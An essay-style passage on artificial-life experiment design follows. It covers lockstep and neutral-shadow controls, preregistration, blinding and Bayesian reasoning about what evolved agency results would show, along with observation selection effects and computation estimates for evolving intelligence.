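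### Runs in which reproduction is random

A trait can spread without being useful, because some lineages are luckier than others. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, developed a way to measure how much luck contributes. They studied Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. Each genotype $i$ has a counter $a_i(t)$ that goes up by one for every time step in which the genotype exists. The average over the $D(t)$ genotypes present is the *mean activity*:

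$$\bar A(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_i a_i(t)$$

Genotypes that help their carriers survive should last longer and raise this average. To measure how long genotypes last by chance, Bedau and colleagues paired every run with a *neutral shadow* population. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a random member of the shadow reproduces with the same mutation rate, and whenever an agent dies in Echo, a random member of the shadow dies. They then subtracted the shadow's activity from Echo's.

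Subtracting the shadow's activity matters most when little is happening. With almost no mutation, Echo contains one genotype that gets older, so its raw activity climbs steadily. The shadow's activity climbs in the same way, so the difference is zero. Echo also matched its shadow, showing no adaptation, when agents rarely interacted and needed few resources to stay alive. With moderate mutation, frequent interaction and higher resource needs, Echo did show adaptation, with activity significantly greater than the shadow's.

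Members of Echo's shadow have a genotype but no location, and they can't eat or fight, so they can't be used to compare behaviour. Yaeger and colleagues solved this problem in Polyworld with *lockstep* runs. They first ran the world normally and recorded every birth and death. Then they restarted it from the same conditions and made births and deaths happen at the recorded times, but chose at random which creatures reproduced and which died. The creatures still moved, saw and ate, but nothing they did affected how many offspring they had. The researchers call the normal runs *driven* and the lockstep runs *passive*.

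They ran ten pairs for 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations, and measured neural complexity, which is high when the parts of a network both specialise and share information. For the first 4,000 steps, it rose significantly faster in the driven runs. By about step 7,000 the passive runs had caught up, and from step 8,000 to the end they stayed ahead, averaging 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues explain that selection found networks that were good enough and then preserved them. In the passive runs, mutation kept altering the genes until about half the bits were on and half off. (Their significance threshold is the usual one for a difference in a single predicted direction, although they applied it in both directions. The late difference lasted for over 20,000 steps, so it is probably real anyway.)

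Without the passive runs, selection would have seemed to cause the whole rise in complexity. Comparing only the final networks would have suggested that selection holds complexity back, and would have missed that it contributed to the rise early on. A lockstep run would also be a good way to test whether selection produced the large networks in Genesis and the growing sensitivity to messages in JaxLife, since drift could explain both.

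But comparing a population with its shadow doesn't show who set the standard for success. Avida populations rewarded for logic would evolve EQU far more often than their shadows, even though people wrote the reward. A shadow also requires a list of births and deaths, which are hard to identify in a world like Flow-Lenia, where blobs merge and convert one another's matter. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge a related "emergence problem": their statistics work only after someone has decided what the system's components are. This decision becomes harder when less is built into the substrate.

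Shadows are possible in some of these worlds. In a soup of programs, researchers could log each time one program overwrites another, and have the shadow copy a random program over a random partner each time. For patterns that persist without copying themselves, *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) describes another control. Patterns form at random, with different lifetimes in the main condition and the same lifetime in the control. With different lifetimes, the population became concentrated in fewer, longer-lived patterns. However, a formula in the model assigns the lifetimes, so the model demonstrates how selection by persistence works, but not that such selection arises without human help.

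### Comparisons with luck and with unevolved patterns

Random search should also get as many attempts as evolution does. This can change the conclusion, as it did when Knierim and colleagues found that suitably tuned random sampling produced replicators faster than BFF. *From Entropy to Information* tested a billion random 15-instruction programs in Avida's language and found 58 self-replicators, about one in 17 million. If a run tries hundreds of millions of programs of that length, chance is enough to explain the appearance of a replicator.

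Complicated structure isn't proof that selection favoured it either. In *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (2026), parents were chosen at random from the population, and interlocking solutions to a simulated game could still evolve. Some runs treated any mutation that lowered the score as lethal, while others let every offspring live. The study also compared the number of genes in evolved solutions with the number in randomly sampled ones, which is the right comparison for testing whether evolution favours elaborate solutions.

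Unevolved patterns provide another baseline, but researchers could exaggerate the effect of evolution by choosing weak ones. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) avoids this by treating the sampling rule as part of the null model. A fixed rule for each kind of world generates the random controls, and nobody redraws them after seeing the scores. In one Flow-Lenia comparison, the controls also start with the same arrangement of matter as the optimised patterns.

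It would help to include a few hand-made creatures that definitely flee or remember. If a measure doesn't detect memory in a creature built to remember, its failure to detect memory in the evolved creatures is weak evidence that they lack it.

### Fixing the criteria and hiding the labels

Before the main runs, researchers should publish their measures, the threshold for each, the number of runs and the results they would count as failure. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because expense no longer discourages people from trying one analysis after another. A researcher who tries 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" sign of agency where there is none.

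*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns of the same danger in simulations that compare statistical methods, where undisclosed changes to the design or analysis can lead to overoptimistic conclusions.

The choice of analysis can change an experiment's conclusion. Plantec and colleagues compared evolutionary activity in the basic version of Flow-Lenia with two variants, and both variants scored much higher. But the score depended on how much matter a world contained, and when they divided it by total mass, the order reversed. They reported both results, but less careful researchers could have published only the result that fitted their theory.

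Preregistration is awkward when researchers are looking for results they can't predict. Hamon (2025) says in *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* that he and his colleagues often watched their simulations first and then designed measures for what they had seen. This is reasonable as long as they don't use the same runs to test their findings. Researchers can explore one batch of random worlds, write down what they think they have found, and test it on a fresh batch.

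They should also let others choose some of the measures and keep them secret until the world is finished, so that nobody can tune the world to score well. *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (2020) recommends working with a "team of rivals", sceptics who develop competing explanations. Such sceptics would be well suited to choosing the secret measures.

The same paper describes blinding in one software experiment. The person who extracted the measurements didn't know the goal, the hypotheses or which treatment each participant had received, and the analysts didn't learn this information until they had finished. For evolved creatures, someone outside the team could mix recordings from normal runs, lockstep runs and unevolved patterns, and replace the labels with random codes. If analysts saw "fear" just as often in lockstep creatures as in normal ones, their use of the word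 would reflect how they interpret what they see.

Blinding can fail if the analysts can guess the labels. In Polyworld, genes stayed more uniform under selection than in the lockstep runs, so an analyst who saw a whole population might recognise which kind of run it came from. Showing the analysts one creature at a time would make this harder. These steps reduce the influence of human concepts on measurement and interpretation, but the analysts would still be looking for categories that people invented.

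### Adding human input in steps

Since nobody can remove every human contribution, researchers should vary the ones that remain. They could run a simulated world with no sensor for hazards, then with a sensor that responds only to contact, then with one that works at a distance. They could also raise a reward from zero in small steps, or compare an untrained network with one trained in another simulation and one trained on human text. If a behaviour is equally common at every level of a contribution, that contribution probably isn't its cause.

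Hamon's thesis contains a comparison of this kind for the search route. The full search found 486 moving Lenia patterns, compared with 387 when the obstacles were removed. The search found only 110 when it drew its targets uniformly at random instead of favouring ones just beyond those already reached. Much of the full search's success therefore depended on a human decision about which targets to try.

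Cicala and colleagues tested eight levels of the penalty for long calculations, with 100 runs at each. Stopping early only during the arithmetic test correlated weakly with the penalty (0.21), so the penalty encouraged this behaviour but did not make it inevitable.

Adding a new part to a creature often changes several things at once. Creatures that can release a chemical signal, for example, also use energy to make it. Sharma separated the effect of the signal from the effect of the energy use with a *sham control*, in which creatures use the energy but the chemical never enters the world. In ten runs of 50,000 generations for each condition, the complexity of the creatures' actions was the same, 0.068. Sharma concludes that the signal made no difference. That may be right, but a measure that never changes would give the same result, so we would also need to see the measure rise in some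 other condition.

Results from these steps may not extend to a world with no human input, because removing the last of that input may be what changes the outcome. In Avida, EQU still evolved when Lenski and colleagues withdrew one or two of the eight rewards for simpler functions, but never when they withdrew all eight.

### Which results would implicate the designer?

Suppose researchers draw 100 random worlds and run each in four conditions, with and without a ready-made hazard sensor, and with either selection or lockstep reproduction. They count the worlds in which creatures flee hazards by a criterion fixed in advance. Here are four invented sets of results:

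| | No sensor, lockstep | No sensor, selection | Sensor, lockstep | Sensor, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 4 | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| Result B | 4 | 5 | 38 | 40 |
| Result C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 44 |
| Result D | 39 | 41 | 40 | 42 |

In result A, fleeing becomes ten times as common under selection even without the sensor, so the creatures must have evolved some other way to respond to hazards. In result B, the sensor has almost the same effect with or without selection, so the designer probably built in much of the behaviour, perhaps by connecting the sensor to the creatures' movement.

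In result C, fleeing requires both selection and a sensor. Selection adds 38 worlds with fleeing when there is a sensor and only one when there isn't. This would be good evidence that selection can produce fleeing when people supply the sense, but no evidence that it can produce the sense itself. In result D, fleeing is common in every condition, which might be because hazards physically push creatures away or because the criterion for fleeing is too generous.

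Even result A doesn't fully rule out the designer's influence, because a fitness function with a bonus for staying away from hazards could produce the same numbers. The researchers would need to show from the component record that reproduction didn't depend on such a bonus, or reduce the bonus in steps and see whether fleeing persisted.

The number of worlds also matters. If selection produces fleeing in 41% of worlds, an experiment with only three worlds would miss it about one time in five.

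### What purity costs

In *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata*, a million births took about two hours on a desktop computer. At that speed, one machine would finish the 400 runs above in about a month. But those patterns evolved towards a picture that somebody had drawn, and creatures in a bare world might need much longer to evolve a response to hazards. If they needed a thousand times as long (another invented number), the experiment would take one machine about 91 years, or a thousand machines about a month.

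More computing power might not be enough. Hamon reports that diversity plateaued in all very long runs of Flow-Lenia. He suspects that its physics lacks something needed for open-ended evolution, although larger grids or different settings might still help. Searching for a better physics could take a huge amount of computation, because researchers would have to run a long simulation of each candidate.

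Bare worlds are also harder to understand. Najarro and colleagues observe that systems rich enough for complex behaviour are usually too opaque to question. They propose studying groups of language-model agents instead, since researchers can read the agents' messages and ask them why they acted. This is attractive for studying how conventions spread, but it doesn't suit this experiment because it lets human concepts back in through the training data. Najarro and colleagues say that behaviour such as forming norms depends on what the models learned in training.

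Without a shared language, a researcher might not recognise an agent. A pattern could actively keep two chemical concentrations in a fixed ratio, but someone looking for goals such as food and safety would see only drifting. The formal measures of agency help, but they still require someone to draw the pattern's boundary and decide what counts as its survival. Hamon also cites an argument by Stepney and Hickinbotham that a truly open-ended system will eventually outgrow any measure based on people's current model of it.

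### Which human input to accept

The best argument for accepting some designer input is that it can reveal what a bare world lacks. Hamon suggests adding a few engineered elements to a stalled system, such as separate niches with different demands. If diversity starts to rise again, researchers will know what was missing and can look for a physics in which the missing element arises by itself. They would learn much less from a bare world that produces nothing.

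A human-designed part can undermine one claim without undermining another. To study whether memory evolves, researchers can reasonably supply bodies, copying and a sense of touch, as long as they don't also supply memory or a reward for using the past. To study whether sensing evolves, they would have to leave out the sense of touch but could supply a place to store information. It makes sense to focus mainly on removing the human concepts most closely related to the claim being tested.

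The drawback of this approach is that engineered structures can, as Hamon notes, restrict evolution to possibilities that the experimenter imagined. Creatures that start with eyes are under little pressure to evolve a stranger way of detecting food, so researchers who always supply eyes won't learn whether the creatures could have evolved one. It would therefore be worth running at least a few of the random worlds without the supplied parts, even if most of them produce nothing.

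## What would a positive or a negative result establish?

Suppose one of those random worlds produces creatures that flee hazards. The less likely fleeing was to appear without selection, the more this result should change our minds. If fleeing would have appeared just as often without selection, we learn nothing about selection, however lifelike the behavior looks.

Bayes's rule makes this exact. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that selection alone can produce fleeing in worlds of this kind, and let $E$ be the observation that the creatures in a run flee. Then

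$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the run. The right side is the odds before the run multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we initially give the hypothesis a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that creatures in a clean world flee in 80% of runs if the hypothesis is true, and seem to flee in 5% if it is false, because of drift or a loose criterion for fleeing. The likelihood ratio is then 16, so observing fleeing in one run raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

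A contaminated world is the same, except that its designer has connected the hazard sensor to the creatures' movement, which by itself makes them flee in 90% of runs. Creatures now fail to flee only when selection and the wiring both fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of runs if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% if it is false. They therefore flee in 98% of runs if it is true and 90.5% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.905, or about 1.08, so seeing creatures flee raises the probability of the hypothesis from 20% to only 21%.

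Recordings of the two worlds could look identical. The worlds differ in how often fleeing would appear without selection, which lockstep runs measure. Repeating the contaminated world wouldn't help much, because every repeat contains the same wiring. Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, allow for a similar problem in the search for life on other planets. If life can spread from planet to planet, two inhabited neighbours may share a single origin.

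### What a clean success would show

A single success in a clean world would show that selection in that substrate can be enough to produce the measured property. For example, if creatures fled under selection but not in lockstep runs, and nothing in the component record specified fleeing, this would show that fleeing doesn't require a designer with a concept of danger.

A positive result would not show that fleeing usually evolves. If fleeing evolved in one of 100 random worlds, the rate among such worlds could be from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the researchers had kept that world because it looked promising, we couldn't estimate the rate at all.

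A positive result also wouldn't show that the property matches the human concept it is named after. In the four-tier version of Lenia, The Shape of Experience reports a self-model salience score of 0.99 for evolved patterns and 0.83 for unevolved ones, but neither kind stores any information about itself. A reader who saw only the name and the 0.99 would badly misunderstand what had evolved.

Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, cite a rule from astronomy. To be confident of having detected life, researchers need either a strong prior reason to expect it in that environment or a sign that nothing else is likely to produce. Nobody has a strong prior reason to expect memory or fleeing in a randomly chosen artificial world, so researchers looking for either one need measures that a system without it would rarely satisfy.

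### Would it shift the burden of proof?

*The Shape of Experience* expresses hope that a positive result would establish more. *The Uncontaminated Test* concedes that no experiment can prove that experience is structure, but argues that a good enough one would make this the default view.

In one thought experiment, a population has never encountered human language. When its members show the structure that the theory calls suffering, they withdraw and emit signals that translate as distress. Experimenters then intervene by transmitting the creatures' own signal for a threat, changing the local physics much as a drug changes brain chemistry, and putting the creatures in real danger. If structure, signals and behaviour change together every time, the connection between them is causal. According to the author, anyone who still denies that the creatures feel anything is relying on a metaphysical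 commitment that the evidence doesn't support, like someone who defends geocentrism after Copernicus.

So far the author claims partial success with danger and with changes to the physics. Nobody has tried speaking to the patterns, because they have no language.

If, as the author says in defence of the argument, "the structure is doing the causal work either way," then structure, signals and behaviour will change together whether or not the creatures feel anything. The correlations between them are therefore not evidence of experience. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader who gave experience a 1% chance beforehand should still give it 1%. The comparison with geocentrism doesn't fit, because astronomers could test geocentrism against its rivals by looking at the phases of Venus.

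A defender could answer that the simpler hypothesis is that structure and experience are identical, since it doesn't need an extra ingredient that might be missing. This is a reasonable argument, but it concerns how likely the hypothesis was before the experiment, and someone could have made it without running the experiment.

The experiment would still remove one reason for doubt. Some people dismiss a language model's talk of fear only because the model learned it from human writing. They couldn't dismiss an evolved pattern on that ground, so the burden of proof would shift to them, and they would have to find another reason or change their minds.

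Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, describes a more general difficulty with such tests. A theory of consciousness predicts what a system experiences from its internal workings, and researchers check the prediction against what they infer from its behaviour. But two systems can behave alike and work differently. For any neural network with internal loops, some network without loops produces practically the same outputs from the same inputs. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a kind of integration, can assign some consciousness to the looped network but must assign none to the one without loops. Because the two networks behave alike, we would infer the same about both, so at least one of the theory's predictions conflicts with that inference.

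A theory can avoid such conflicts by basing its predictions on behaviour alone, but then the predictions only restate the evidence and can't turn out to be false. Hoel calls such a theory trivial.

The Shape of Experience faces both sides of Hoel's dilemma. Integration is one of its six scores, so a creature with the same behaviour but different wiring could get a different score. It also seems to have counted growth in both the scores and the behaviour, so part of the match between them was almost guaranteed. The dilemma isn't decisive, because a defender could say that behaviour is a poor guide to experience in a system built to imitate another. But that defender could no longer use a match between structure and behaviour as evidence that the structure is felt.

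### Five explanations for a failure

Now suppose that the creatures in every world show no sign of memory. Perhaps selection can't produce memory without human concepts, but there are at least four other explanations. A creature with memory that the researchers build by hand would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Run some worlds ten times as long | Memory appears late, or its precursors are still spreading |
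| Poor substrate | Try to build a creature with memory | Nobody can, or the creature soon falls apart |
| Weak selection | Release it among creatures without memory | Its descendants don't spread |
| Wrong measure | Apply the measure to it | The measure doesn't detect its memory |
| False hypothesis | All of the above | The other four explanations fail |

Even if the other four explanations are ruled out, the hypothesis may be false only for populations that start where these did. Memory, like learning on Avida's unpredictable trails, may depend on simpler habits that brought these populations no reward.

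The Shape of Experience also lists possible explanations for a failure: the theory is wrong, the substrate is too poor, the measures are wrong, or the translation of the signals is wrong. The author says that each kind of failure would be informative, but that is true only if researchers can tell which kind they have. Without checks chosen in advance, they can always blame the substrate and build another.

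Some of the author's own comparisons show how to do better. One kept the same substrate but changed the selection by making droughts gradually harsher and less predictable. The evolved patterns then held together 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points better than unevolved ones in four kinds of drought that were not used during their evolution. The gains are small, but the unchanged substrate can't explain them.

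Another comparison changed how cells choose which neighbours influence them and left the rest of the physics the same. Populations died out more than 30 times in a row when the range of this attention was fixed, but survived when the range could evolve. This is good evidence that the fixed range caused the extinctions.

The version that penalised patterns for having mass illustrates weak selection. Drought was meant to be deadly, but 98% of the unevolved patterns survived it. When nearly everything survives, better defences give little survival advantage, so a failure to evolve them isn't surprising.

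### What 50 failures rule out

The bound calculated earlier for Avida populations that never evolved EQU applies here too. If memory evolves in none of 50 independently drawn worlds, we can reject any rate above about 5.8% at the usual 5% level.

Angerhausen and colleagues study the same problem for planets. They ask what astronomers could conclude about the frequency of life if they surveyed $N$ planets and found none inhabited. They describe beliefs about the frequency before the survey with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Every planet without life adds 1 to $\beta$:

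$$\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta + N).$$

If we start by treating every frequency as equally likely ($\alpha = \beta = 1$), then after 50 failures there is a 95% chance that the true frequency is below 5.7%, almost the same as the earlier bound. If we start more optimistically, counting Earth as one success and Mars and Venus as two failures ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 3$), the limit rises to about 8.5%. Angerhausen and colleagues conclude that starting beliefs make relatively little difference after 20 to 50 perfect observations. To be 99.9% sure that the frequency is below 10%, astronomers would need about 80 such observations.

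If 20 of the 50 worlds never produced a replicator, nothing evolved in them, so only 30 worlds tested the hypothesis and the bound rises from 5.8% to 9.5%. If the measure also misses memory half the time, the bound doubles to 19%.

The bound also covers only worlds that researchers draw by the same rule, run for the same time and examine with the same measure. In Lenski and colleagues' experiments, the bound of 5.8% was correct for populations rewarded only for EQU, but nearly half of populations evolved EQU when they were also rewarded for simpler functions. Similarly, researchers could infer very little about worlds with a simulated chemistry from 50 failures among worlds made from ordinary computer instructions.

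### Does human help make a failure more informative?

A failure can seem more convincing when the experiment was contaminated, because creatures that don't flee even with the designer's help would surely not have fled without it. On this view, contamination that favours agency makes a negative result stronger evidence, although it weakens a positive one. We can extend the invented example to see when this is right. The hypothesis is still that selection *alone* can produce fleeing, and the last two columns show how a single run changes the odds that it is true.

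| World | Runs with fleeing if the hypothesis is true | If it is false | Fleeing multiplies the odds by | No fleeing divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human help | 80% | 5% | 16 | 4.75 |
| Designer wires the sensor to movement | 98% | 90.5% | 1.08 | 4.75 |
| Designer supplies a sensor that selection can use | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 20 |
| Designer's contribution gets in the way | 10% | 5% | 2 | 1.06 |

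A negative result is still stronger evidence than a positive one when the designer supplies a sensor. A population that could have evolved fleeing without the sensor will almost certainly evolve it with one, so failure is strong evidence that the population couldn't have done it unaided. Success is only weak evidence that it could have, because many populations that need the sensor will also succeed when given one.

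When the designer wires the sensor to movement, a success provides almost no evidence, but a failure provides exactly as much as it would in the clean world. This is because the wiring works or fails for reasons unrelated to selection, and the few runs where it fails are the same test as the clean world. Failures are rarer with this wiring, which can make them seem more significant than they are.

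The asymmetry fails most clearly when the designer's contribution is a hindrance. The Shape of Experience built a memory tier into its Lenia worlds, and the tier died out. This contamination was meant to favor agency, but the extinction shows only that the design was bad.

Measures based on familiar animals cause a similar problem. They make researchers more likely to find agency that resembles ours, even where there is none, and to miss agency that doesn't. So they can weaken both positive and negative results. Before researchers treat a failure as especially strong evidence, they should show that the help they gave works, for instance by checking that it speeds up the evolution of something simpler.

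### The one known success

Agency has evolved without human concepts at least once, in life on Earth. Animals sensed, remembered and pursued goals long before humans existed. So it is possible in a world with Earth's chemistry, but how often it happens and whether it can happen in a computer remain open questions. Since evolution succeeded in the only case we know well, we might expect it to succeed in many others.

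Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why this doesn't follow. They discuss human-level intelligence, because some philosophers and engineers argue that people should be able to build it if blind evolution could produce it. They compare the possibility that it evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$. In both cases, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did, which is an *observation selection effect*. We were certain to find a success in our past however rare such successes are, so the one we observe seems to have a likelihood ratio of 1. Angerhausen and colleagues similarly criticize the optimistic starting point that counts Earth as a success.

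Philosophers disagree about whether the ratio is 1. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of a suitable kind. All evolved observers find intelligence in their past, so the ratio is 1. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Easy evolution would produce $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers, so our existence is overwhelming evidence for it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would outweigh almost any biological evidence against it. They acknowledge that some people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion from almost no data.

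People who watch artificial worlds exist whether or not anything evolves in those worlds, so they avoid this selection effect. If memory evolves in none of 50 worlds, they can still count the failures. This is a good reason to run the experiments even though life has already succeeded once. But a similar selection effect arises if researchers publish only the worlds in which something interesting happened.

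### What other animals add

Life on Earth also provides evidence from traits that our existence didn't guarantee. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) states that we can argue that a step is probable on a random planet only if it happened outside our own line of ancestry, and only for planets where the earlier steps have already occurred. For example, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and that these are equally likely. Observers don't need other animals to echolocate, so finding that some do makes the higher figure 100 times as probable as the lower one.

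Intelligence has also evolved outside the human lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows make tools and elephants use them, though their lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. Such *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability, suggests that complex learning and memory are not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist.

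All of these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so the evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which may have required extraordinary luck. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that a shared ancestor already had. The lineages may share later luck as well. If large brains became worthwhile on land only after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same accident as we do.

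The evidence doesn't extend to human-level intelligence either. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, rejects the idea that other species are waiting to move into an "intelligence niche" and argues that human-like intelligence, the kind that can build radio telescopes, is not a convergent feature of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom agree that no other species has reached it independently, but add that the first species to do so may prevent others from following. This disagreement matters less for the properties that artificial-life researchers usually look for, such as sensing, memory and flexible action, which an octopus has whether or not its descendants could have evolved human-like intelligence.

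The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. Call a step *hard* if it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. Among planets that complete $n$ hard steps within a habitable period $t_0$, the share that have completed them by an earlier time $t_e$ is roughly

$$\left(\frac{t_e}{t_0}\right)^n.$$

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce us and should remain habitable for about 1.1 billion more. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if seven hard steps were necessary, only 21% of planets that evolved intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With 50 steps, the formula gives about 2 in 100,000. So our history probably contained at most a few hard steps, although even one could make intelligence very rare. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the same dates that intelligence probably is rare, because if it usually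 evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.

*Evolution in the Multiverse* suggests that artificial life may also have to pass through a series of easy and hard steps. If so, a population could look stagnant for almost its whole history and still be one lucky mutation away from something new. This makes it hard to rule out that a negative result came from running the experiment for too little time.

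### How much computation would evolution need?

One way to judge whether an experiment ran for long enough is to estimate how much computation life used. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any moment, each performing about $10^4$ operations per second, like a nematode worm. Over the roughly $10^{16}$ seconds since neurons appeared, the total is

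$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ operations}.$$

A machine that performed $10^{18}$ operations per second would need more than 200,000 times the age of the universe to match this.

The estimate is very uncertain. When Cotra used it to forecast how much computation advanced AI would require, she added a spread of about five orders of magnitude and said she had spent less time on this estimate than on her others. The estimate may be too high because natural populations are larger than necessary and survival depends partly on luck. It may be too low because it leaves out whatever came before neurons.

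Ahuja and Schmidt tried a different method in their draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They calculated how much computation all the energy Earth has received from the Sun could power at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. This gave upper limits of $2 \times 10^{40}$ and $6 \times 10^{40}$ operations, slightly below Cotra's figure.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that one must simulate the world that stimulates the neurons as well as the neurons themselves. The extra computation depends on how detailed that world must be. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft uses about $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations per second. Running one such world for $10^{16}$ seconds would add a negligible $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations. But if each of the $10^{21}$ animals needed surroundings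 that detailed, the total would rise to about $5 \times 10^{48}$.

Shulman and Bostrom's own range is even wider. They estimate that repeating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within a year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, although their starting figures seem to give at least $10^{34}$. If Earth was exceptionally lucky, researchers would have to simulate many planets, which would take even more computation.

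They expect engineers to be more efficient than nature, perhaps by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. They suggest, for example, designing an environment to reward the kind of intelligence the engineers want. This makes sense for building AI, but an experiment on what selection can do by itself can't use that shortcut, because the shortcut puts the human concept of intelligence into the selection.

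All these figures are for evolving human-level intelligence, and simpler properties can need far less computation. Pontes and his colleagues saw learning evolve in Avida with a tiny fraction of that amount, though they had to define the score and supply the sensor.
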